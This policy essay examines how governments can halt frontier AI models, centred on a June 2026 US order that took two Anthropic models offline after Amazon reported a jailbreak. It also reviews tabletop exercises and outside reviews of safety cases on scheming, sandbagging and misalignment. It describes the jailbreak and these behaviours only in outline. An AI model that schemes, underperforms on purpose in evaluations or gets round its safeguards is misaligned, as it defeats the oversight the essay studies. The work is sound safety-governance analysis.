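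The players in Two Moonshots were also close to a deployment decision, although the company presented it as a request for help. Deployment includes internal use, and a company that believes it has AGI is probably already using it, perhaps to build the next version. By supplying money, electricity or classified data, the government would help the company do more of this without first deciding whether it was safe. An organiser could ask the players to decide this directly. In turn 2, the company's testers could report behaviour they can't explain, and the committee would have to advise whether the company should stop using the system while they investigate, with the Chinese programme still under way.

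## Legal powers and deadlines, in the exercises and in 2026

A committee that wants a company to stop using its AI system needs either the legal power to order it or enough influence to persuade the company. Within two weeks in June 2026, the American government used its legal power to make Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third, although President Trump had just signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

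### Who can stop a model, and how fast

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, giving agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and the head of CISA. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The public release can come later, so ordinary customers might wait longer than 30 days.

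Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because an agency may still have the power to restrict a model under another law, and the order expressly preserves such powers. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service points out gaps in the voluntary scheme in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Major developers might decline to join, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find problems. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory without a statute authorizing it.

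Outside Washington, the laws mostly give officials information, and only the EU's also lets them withdraw a model. The table describes each law as adopted.

| Government | What officials can do about a model | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Test it if the developer agrees; restrict it through export controls, on contested legal grounds | Up to 30 days for the tests; a restriction can take effect at once |
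| California | Receive incident reports and seek fines for breaches | 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York | Receive incident reports and seek fines for breaches | 72 hours for a report, starting on 1 January 2027 |
| EU | Evaluate it; request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it; impose fines | 2 to 15 days for a first incident report under the EU's code of practice; none for a decision to withdraw |
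| UK | Test it if the developer agrees | None for the tests |

In the EU, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can fine a developer that refuses a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, too late for the events of June. The British government set up its AI Security Institute without legal power to demand a model or delay its release. A British minister in the power-grid case would therefore probably have to ask the company to wait.

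Reporting deadlines start only when there is an incident to report. The American withdrawal began with a weakness that researchers had found in a model's safeguards, before anyone had reported harm from it. California's definition of a critical safety incident would probably not have covered that weakness.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work.

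The government already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over access to an earlier Mythos model. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

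On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned to White House officials during a call about something else that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way round its safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. He did so that day, adding that every leading company's models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

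Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico, says the effort lasted about 24 hours. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not previously indicated that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat.

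According to an Anthropic source, officials phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. They mentioned a national security threat but didn't describe it. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

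Lutnick's letter was formally about foreigners, but complying with it meant taking the models offline. A US official told Axios that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising this, and that Lutnick said taking them offline was the goal. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction.

### The law Lutnick used

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for a particular item or customer. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

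Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

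Commerce had to interpret both grounds more broadly than before. It had never treated an AI model, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software, and Congress was considering a bill to give it that power. The department then turned a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The firm accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about those services a factual basis.

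Lutnick didn't need other departments to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said a letter of this kind doesn't require their formal approval, S&P Global (2026) reports.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, so Anthropic needed a settlement with the government long before it could expect a final court ruling.

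### What the evidence showed

Lutnick gave no details of the danger in his letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, though it had also obtained a report that it believed had prompted the order. According to the report, Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

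Anthropic then tried weaker models on the same tasks. Many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it named could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked questions any ordinary defender would ask. CyberScoop, a security news site, also found that the reports the administration relied on described abilities already available in older models.

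The government's case rested partly on the underlying model. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach Mythos's level. Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Kessler denied that the department had acted on a phone call. He said it had evaluated the risks itself, and pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments.

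These arguments partly address different questions. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this jailbreak gave an attacker little that he couldn't get elsewhere. But Fable 5's safeguards restricted public access to a much more capable system, and an official could reasonably worry that someone who had found a minor jailbreak would soon find a more serious one. The most relevant evidence on that risk came from before the launch. Anthropic said that testers, including the American government and the UK institute, had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. It also admitted that someone would probably find one eventually.

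The 90-minute deadline is hard to justify on the published evidence. If officials were worried about the underlying abilities, they could have acted earlier, since they had known about Mythos since April. A source close to Anthropic also told Axios that the company had notified them several times of the planned release. If the jailbreak was the concern, a few days of testing would have shown how common the ability was. Officials may have had better reasons that they couldn't disclose. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported concerns.

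### Nineteen days to bring the models back

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. A round of talks ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place and no agreement on next steps.

On 18 June, six days after the shutdown, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria he would use to restore access, and who in the administration would decide. They apparently couldn't find the answers in anything the government had published.

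In the talks, Anthropic tried to show that it had already solved the problem. The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA told the company its changes weren't good enough, and it made more. Several agencies took part, and their heads approved the changes one after another.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

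Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the filter stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. When the filter blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 model answers instead. The filter also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming.

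Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important future models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. In the letter lifting the controls, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to consider reimposing them if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

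The settlement therefore covered much more than the flaw Amazon had found. Besides a filter for one technique, it included promises about models Anthropic had not yet built. A government that wants such promises has a reason to keep a model offline after the technical problem is solved. The published accounts don't show whether the government did so here, but a fixed list of conditions on 12 June would have made it easier to tell.

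### OpenAI waits without an order

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

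OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It said publicly that it was acting at the government's request. It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and the company released the model broadly two days later. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light" in a statement that Axios added to its *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

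The official was right about the executive order. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. The think tank is liberal and regularly criticises Trump, but its description is fair. If anything, OpenAI was worse off than a company seeking an ordinary licence, because it had no published criteria, deadline or right of appeal.

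The administration reportedly finished its framework for testing new models in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators have written to ask for details, according to the Center for American Progress. Some secrecy is sensible, since a developer that knew the NSA's exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, but that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision or how long a review can last.

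### What the exercises foresaw, and what they missed

Several gaps that players found in the exercises also appeared in June. In Two Moonshots, players wanted a quick way to verify a company's technical claims, and some wanted to bypass normal procedure. Officials in June had CAISI to check such claims, but within about a day of Jassy's call they were already giving Anthropic a deadline. They could move that fast because they used a letter that needed no interagency review. The European officials in the FlowGPT sessions depended on what the developer chose to tell them. The American government likewise relied on engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI to explain and adjust their own systems, though its agencies could test the results.

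The Robot Insurgency players struggled because they had no way to shut down the dangerous machines. The government switched off Fable 5 more easily. Lutnick had no law written for the purpose either, but he used one written for something else, and the models were offline nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. This worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers that it or its partners controlled and obeyed a letter it thought was wrong, but it would not have worked on an open-weight model.

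The exercises also gave players little practice at ending a restriction. RAND's sessions stop after the second turn, so a group that suspends a model doesn't usually have to say what would allow its return. In June, the government took about a day to go from a warning to a shutdown, and then 19 days to restore both models. Officials had to decide which fixes were good enough while the company lost business and foreign governments complained. A third turn, in which the company returns with a partial fix and two agencies disagree about it, would let players practice that decision.

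Players in a RAND session learn about the crisis from an expert with no stake in it. The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, so it could have had a motive to help Anthropic or to harm it. An organiser could recreate this situation by having a company with mixed interests deliver the evidence, and see whether any player asks for a second opinion before acting on it.

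Personal history is even harder to simulate. One official told Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic another chance and now regretted it. "They screwed us", the official said of the company. Players in RAND's light role-play don't start with a grudge. Organisers could write one into the briefings, but the players would know it was invented, and most would probably be more forgiving than the people they were playing.

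The twelve questions from Congress would make a good test for players in future exercises. Before the players sign an order, the facilitator could ask them to answer four or five, such as whether other models have the same ability and who can lift the restriction. Players who can't answer may still be right to act, but they will know which questions they haven't settled.

### Agreeing the response in advance

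After the June shutdown, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way of rating jailbreaks, similar to the escalation thresholds the FlowGPT players had wanted. Under Anthropic's proposal, people would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

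The result depends heavily on how they combine the scores. Suppose Amazon's technique gets 1 out of 5 for each of the first two points and 4 for each of the others (these numbers are invented). The average is 2.5, which sounds moderately serious, but the product is 16 out of 625, which sounds trivial. Multiplying makes more sense here, because a jailbreak that is easy to use but adds nothing to an attacker's abilities does little harm.

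But a low score on the first point largely determines the result, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that point on 12 June. Anthropic could measure it only by running the same tasks on other models. A threshold of this kind would have helped that Friday only if someone the government trusted could have made the comparison overnight. Companies that sell AI models are also drafting the scale, so officials may want their own scorers.

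A simpler rule, to suspend any model as capable as Mythos whenever someone finds a jailbreak, would be easy to apply but almost unworkable. If ten such models were on the market and each had a 20% chance of a new minor jailbreak in a given month, there would be an 89% chance that the government had to suspend at least one that month. Anthropic similarly warned in June that the standard behind the order would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied it to everyone.

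The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed warning levels, which could let officials raise an alert before they are ready to order anything. On the Thursday evening, a low level might have required Amazon to send its report to Anthropic and CAISI, and both to reply by morning. At a higher level, officials might have brought in the NSA and told allied governments that they could lose access. The main risk is that officials will avoid lowering the level for fear that an attack will follow. The colour-coded terrorism scale that the United States used from 2002 to 2011 never fell below the middle of its five levels.

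Governments and developers could also exchange "if this, then that" plans before a crisis. A company might promise that if a trusted tester confirms a serious jailbreak, it will send all hacking-related requests to a weaker model within six hours. In return, the government might promise to share its evidence and not to demand a full withdrawal during those six hours. Anthropic ended up with a version of this arrangement, in which Opus 4.8 now answers the requests that the new filter blocks. If the two sides had agreed on it beforehand, they might have kept Fable 5 available for everything else.

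Such plans are also weak because either side can break a promise that no law enforces, and each may distrust the other's judgment of what counts as "serious". Anthropic has said it will begin emergency measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but only after someone confirms the severity, and the whole dispute in June would have been over that confirmation.

All of these proposals require people to guess what the next emergency will look like. Lawfare, a national security law publication, expects future shocks to involve biological threats and open-source models, and a scale for software jailbreaks would be of little use against either. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* discusses triggers based on the amount of computing power used in training. Even these seemingly objective triggers can go out of date, because developers can get more ability from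 less computing power as methods improve, or add abilities after training through fine-tuning, without crossing the threshold. The article recommends using any trigger only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous abilities and an authority to update the criteria.

Lawmakers would probably do better to set the procedure in advance than to try to list every danger. A law could specify who may suspend a model, for how long, and what they must show to continue the suspension. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure and court review. While objecting to the June order, Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

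If the law had allowed a 72-hour suspension that lapsed unless a named official gave the company the evidence and signed a renewal, Lutnick would have had until 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June to do both. Three days might be too short to assess an unfamiliar biological danger, and officials might renew every order out of habit. But they would have to give a written reason each time, which a court could read. For an open-weight model, the 72-hour suspension would have to come before the release.

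## What simulation shows that document review does not

Lawyers at Mayer Brown worked out most of what was unusual about Lutnick's letter without a simulation, by reading it alongside the statute and some old advisory opinions. People who want senior officials to give up an afternoon for role-play should be able to say what it would teach them that careful reading would not.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

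In its safety case on scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these. If both steps are sound, nobody has to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They followed Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for checking whether any credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns. The team then tried to establish which decision the case supported, sketched the system and its surroundings, and worked out four routes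 to severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, tested every step and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify using the model.

Some of the reviewers' findings concerned missing information. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on the case when it deployed Gemini or had written it only as research. The company hadn't defined severe harm in the case, so the reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also hadn't explained whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

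The reviewers also disputed Google DeepMind's assumption that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm inside a company, and so would stop an AI without exceptional stealth. They cited two accidents in which nobody at the company had needed to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release. Google DeepMind could reply that its argument was about sabotage, but if colleagues can miss a harmful change made by accident, they could also miss one made on purpose. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls well short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold.

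The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if the company's claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the stealth of top humans on the tasks tested, but only weak support to the claim that this would hold in real use.

The review took about four person-months. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and spent part of that time supplying analysis the company hadn't published. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. This is encouraging for a minister with five days, because finding a good reason to send a case back may not take three months.

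### A verdict of "low" for different reasons

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), runs to 186 pages. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models with aims their developer doesn't want, rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the milder kinds. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

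Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that a higher risk would have shown up. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

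Jurkovic and colleagues reached these conclusions through a review they describe as relatively lightweight and based only on reading Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

For METR's first review of this kind, in 2025, Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR (2026) later reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the Opus 4.6 model, and expected Anthropic to publish a version close to the revision METR had received in March. A good reviewer can therefore improve a safety document as well as judge it, whereas a two-hour exercise is unlikely to improve one.

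### Which method finds which gap

The gaps that have come up so far can be sorted by who would be most likely to find them.

| Gap | Most likely finder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A key term has no definition, or a premise is doubtful | A reader of the safety case | "Severe harm" in the Gemini case |
| The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one made | A reader who knows about testing | Stealth on test tasks and stealth in real use |
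| Nobody has the power to give the order | A lawyer | A British minister who wants to delay a release |
| Officials disagree about whose decision it is | Players in separate roles | Several agencies with a claim on the same model |
| A plan relies on something the crisis has taken away | Observers of a group under pressure | Phone networks in Robot Insurgency |
| Nobody has collected the relevant facts | An investigator with access | How well a company's monitoring works |

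Readers and lawyers study the argument, the evidence and the powers, while an exercise mostly reveals facts about the players, such as who they think is in charge. A careful reader of Trump's executive order, which gives the director of the NSA a central role, would not have expected the commerce secretary to take two models offline ten days later. An exercise in May might not have predicted that either, but an organiser could have asked each player to write down, before any discussion, who could stop a model and how. If the Commerce player and the NSA player had both named their own agency, the group would have learned about the overlap without a crisis.

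The published exercises provide little evidence on this point because RAND's players all sit on one committee and can agree on a recommendation without settling who would carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's players represented separate agencies and came closer to settling that question.

We have more evidence about what players ask for, because RAND's notetakers record it. These requests often show what players expected to find. The Robot Insurgency players asked which machines they could switch off. The government's list of critical sectors contains no machines, but an analyst could read it many times without noticing this, because the analyst doesn't have to switch anything off.

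Players also have to decide how to respond to evidence they can't check, as in Two Moonshots and the FlowGPT sessions. A desk researcher could have predicted that both groups would want independent testing, but could only have guessed what they would do without it. The Robot Insurgency players said uncertainty would make them more aggressive, though one might expect it to make officials cautious.

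The hardest thing to observe is what a group leaves out when it runs short of time. In Robot Insurgency, one group realised that the telecommunications were probably unsafe to use. An analyst at a desk could have realised this too, but the exercise also showed that the other three groups didn't mention it. That is worth knowing even if the weakness is already well known, because it suggests that someone should be assigned to raise it.

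To count the questions a group fails to ask, an organiser must list in advance the ones it should ask. For the two conflicting evaluations in the power-grid case, the list might include how many attempts each team allowed per run. If nobody asks, observers can record the omission, which ordinary notes of the discussion would not show.

Neither document review nor tabletop exercises produce new evidence about a model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who has worked on one of METR's investigations, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outsiders should spend less effort auditing those claims and more investigating the underlying questions. She also thinks they should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the quality of the investigation. If she is right,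 reviewers could check an argument for which nobody had gathered the facts, and players in an exercise could then act on that same argument.

### What a minister could do with "probably low"

Suppose a minister receives a one-page note about a company's most capable model. An outside reviewer agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe is probably low, but for different reasons. The minister may be tempted to treat this as a pass because the two conclusions match.

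The following example, with invented numbers, shows why the reasons matter. The risk is the product of three probabilities: that the model has harmful aims, that it can act on them on a catastrophic scale, and that the safeguards then fail. The next model is more capable, and everything else stays the same.

| | Harmful aims | Able to act | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 2% | 10% | 20% | 0.04% |
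| Reviewer, current model | 20% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Company, next model | 2% | 50% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer, next model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The company and the reviewer almost agree about the current model, but for the next one the reviewer's estimate is 25 times the company's. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. A minister who accepts the reviewer's reasons should therefore let her approval lapse when a more capable model arrives, and find out now who would tell her about it. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar practice in other industries, where engineers revise the safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

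Delaying a public release may also be the wrong measure, because it would not affect use inside the company. Anthropic argues that, for the kinds of misalignment it knows about or that appear only in certain contexts, customers' use is less likely to lead to catastrophe than internal use. A lawyer might notice this problem when reading the statute, and a player would probably notice it when trying to draft the order.

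In an exercise, one player could accurately quote "low" while another accurately quotes "far from adequate". The first might want to let the company carry on and the second to stop it, and they could argue for an hour without disagreeing about any fact. The facilitator could ask for a single instruction to the company by the end of the turn. A sensible instruction might be to continue using the current model, warn the government before using a more capable one, and show its testers the withheld monitoring examples. Observers would check whether the instruction contained an expiry condition. They could also compare it with the note the minister's staff wrote beforehand, because an aide who shortens a review to "outside experts agree risk is low" has left out the part the minister needed.

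A real event would make a good second turn. On 5 November, 16 days after the misalignment review, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. This time Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

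Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company had told the public that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two, but acknowledged in the private version that it might be more.

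A minister who had approved the model only until its successor became more capable would now face a warning about models that were nearly four months old. She could ask to see the redacted evidence, but that might not settle the matter, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An organiser could reproduce the problem by giving one player the full evidence and everyone else the redacted version. Observers could then see whether the others accept that player's word, and whether they do so more readily when the advice is to do nothing.

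### The objection that everybody knew already

A sceptic could reply that the main findings of these exercises had already been published. Two years before the FlowGPT players asked for independent testing, Buhl and colleagues recommended that governments help outside reviewers to develop, and warned that regulators lacked the capacity to review safety cases properly. The organisers had also left such testing out of the scenario, so the players' request for it isn't surprising.

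This objection is mostly right about the content of the recommendations. If exercises are worth running, it must be for some reason other than discovering that testing is useful.

One defence of tabletop exercises is that they show which gaps hold up a decision. The Gemini reviewers listed nine shortcomings, from an unclear purpose to the lack of proof that the model hadn't underperformed on purpose. All may deserve attention, but a minister can't have all nine fixed by Monday. If her group spends forty minutes unable to write an order because nobody knows who uses the model inside the company, that question should go to the developer first. Faulty notation in the argument, which the reviewers also criticised, can probably wait. The reviewers could rank the gaps themselves, but they would have to guess where the officials would get stuck.

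An organiser could check this defence fairly easily by taking the first item on such a list, giving half the groups the missing information, and seeing whether they decide sooner. RAND's idea of giving players a capability that earlier players requested would test the same thing.

Supporters also argue that an exercise makes a gap feel real to people who control budgets. A finance official who has had to rule on a model without a trusted tester may be more willing to pay for one than a colleague who only read about the problem in a report. That seems likely, but an exercise can be just as persuasive about a gap that matters less. If the same official had played a scenario with excellent testers and no usable law, she might have wanted to fund lawyers instead. Her conclusion would depend on what the organiser left out of the scenario, which is a reason to use exercises for persuasion only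 after someone has checked the priorities by other means.

### A fair comparison

The published accounts of the RAND sessions and of Intelligence Rising don't describe any comparison group that only read the material, so they can't show whether readers would have missed the gaps that players found. Researchers could test this by giving matched groups the same packet, asking some to review it in writing and others to play through it, and comparing the gaps they find.

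A fair comparison would give the two methods equal time. Six people working one day a week for three months put in about 620 hours, while twelve players in a two-hour session put in 24. If the Gemini reviewers found more than a RAND group would have, that might only be because they spent 26 times as many hours.

The study should also compare three formats rather than two. Players talk to one another as well as taking roles, so if they did better than people writing alone, the conversation might be the reason. In the first format, six people would review the packet separately and combine their notes. In the second, six people would discuss it without roles. In the third, six people would play ministers and officials with a deadline. The researchers would match people by experience and then assign them at random, so that the lawyers didn't all end up in one format. Everyone should get the same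 instruction to look for problems. The Gemini reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, and readers without that instruction might be too polite.

The packet could contain twelve planted gaps, with four in the argument and evidence, four in the legal powers and four in the arrangements for carrying out a decision. For example, the playbook might give the job of phoning the company to an official who, according to the staff list, left in March. People who don't know which format a group used would then score its list of gaps.

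If the number of gaps varies between groups using the same format with a standard deviation of two, researchers would need about 17 groups per format, or 51 groups and 306 people in all, for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of two gaps between any two formats. That is a large trial, but RAND had already run at least that many sessions by October 2025. The participants would probably have to be analysts and junior officials, since few countries have enough ministers available.

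Planted gaps favour document reviewers, because anything an organiser writes into a packet can be found by reading it. A dispute over who is in charge may appear only when two people try to take charge. Scorers should therefore also record problems that nobody planted, although this favours the players, because the game itself may cause confusion that would never occur in a ministry.

Adding a second stage is one way to deal with both biases. The researchers would give each format's list to a fresh team of officials, who would use it to repair the plan and then carry out the repaired plan in a drill, with real phone calls to a company that had agreed to take part. The best list would be the one whose users reached a lawful, workable decision soonest. The drills wouldn't show that either method prevents disasters, which are too rare to count in a trial of this size.

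If the readers' lists worked as well as the players', governments could use exercises only for training and look for gaps by reviewing documents, which is cheaper. If the players did better only on the arrangements for carrying out a decision, it would make sense to finish the written review first and give the players its results. They could then spend their two hours on the order, the phone call and who signs.

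## How reliable the findings are and whether governments act on them

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted a faster way to trace attacks carried out with AI. If a security minister cited that finding in a funding request, a Treasury official could fairly ask how much can be concluded from four sessions with invited players. The official might also ask what the government did about the problems it found in its last exercise.

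### What four runs can show

Suppose an issue would come up in 30% of all possible runs of a scenario. If the runs are independent, the chance that four of them all miss it is 0.7⁴, or 24%. With ten runs, as in Viral Uplift, the chance falls to 3%. If a scenario contained ten such issues, four runs would miss two or three of them on average. An organiser would need nine runs for a 95% chance of hearing about an issue this common, and 29 runs for one that comes up in 10% of runs.

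Even a unanimous result is fairly weak evidence. An issue that came up in 47% of all possible runs would still appear in four out of four about 5% of the time, so seeing it in all four supports only a rate above about 47%, at 95% confidence. Ten out of ten would raise that bound to about 74%. For the public's reaction, which two of the four groups discussed, the 95% interval for the rate is about 7% to 93%.

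Smith and colleagues are fairly careful about the reliability of their findings. They usually say how many runs an issue arose in, and they are waiting for "a sufficiently large number of runs" before they judge which policies are best, though they don't say how many that would be.

The runs weren't fully independent either. To sharpen the discussion, the researchers made small changes to the scenario and courses of action along the way. This was a sensible way to improve the exercise, but it meant that later groups played a version earlier groups had helped shape.

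A shared facilitator could matter more. Suppose half of all facilitators ask questions that lead towards a certain issue, and it comes up in 60% of their sessions but never in anyone else's. The issue still comes up in 30% of sessions overall. But if one randomly chosen facilitator leads all four runs, the chance of missing it is 51%, compared with 24% if each run has its own randomly chosen facilitator. Six more runs with the same person would only reduce the 51% to 50%, so an organiser would do better to change the facilitator before adding runs.

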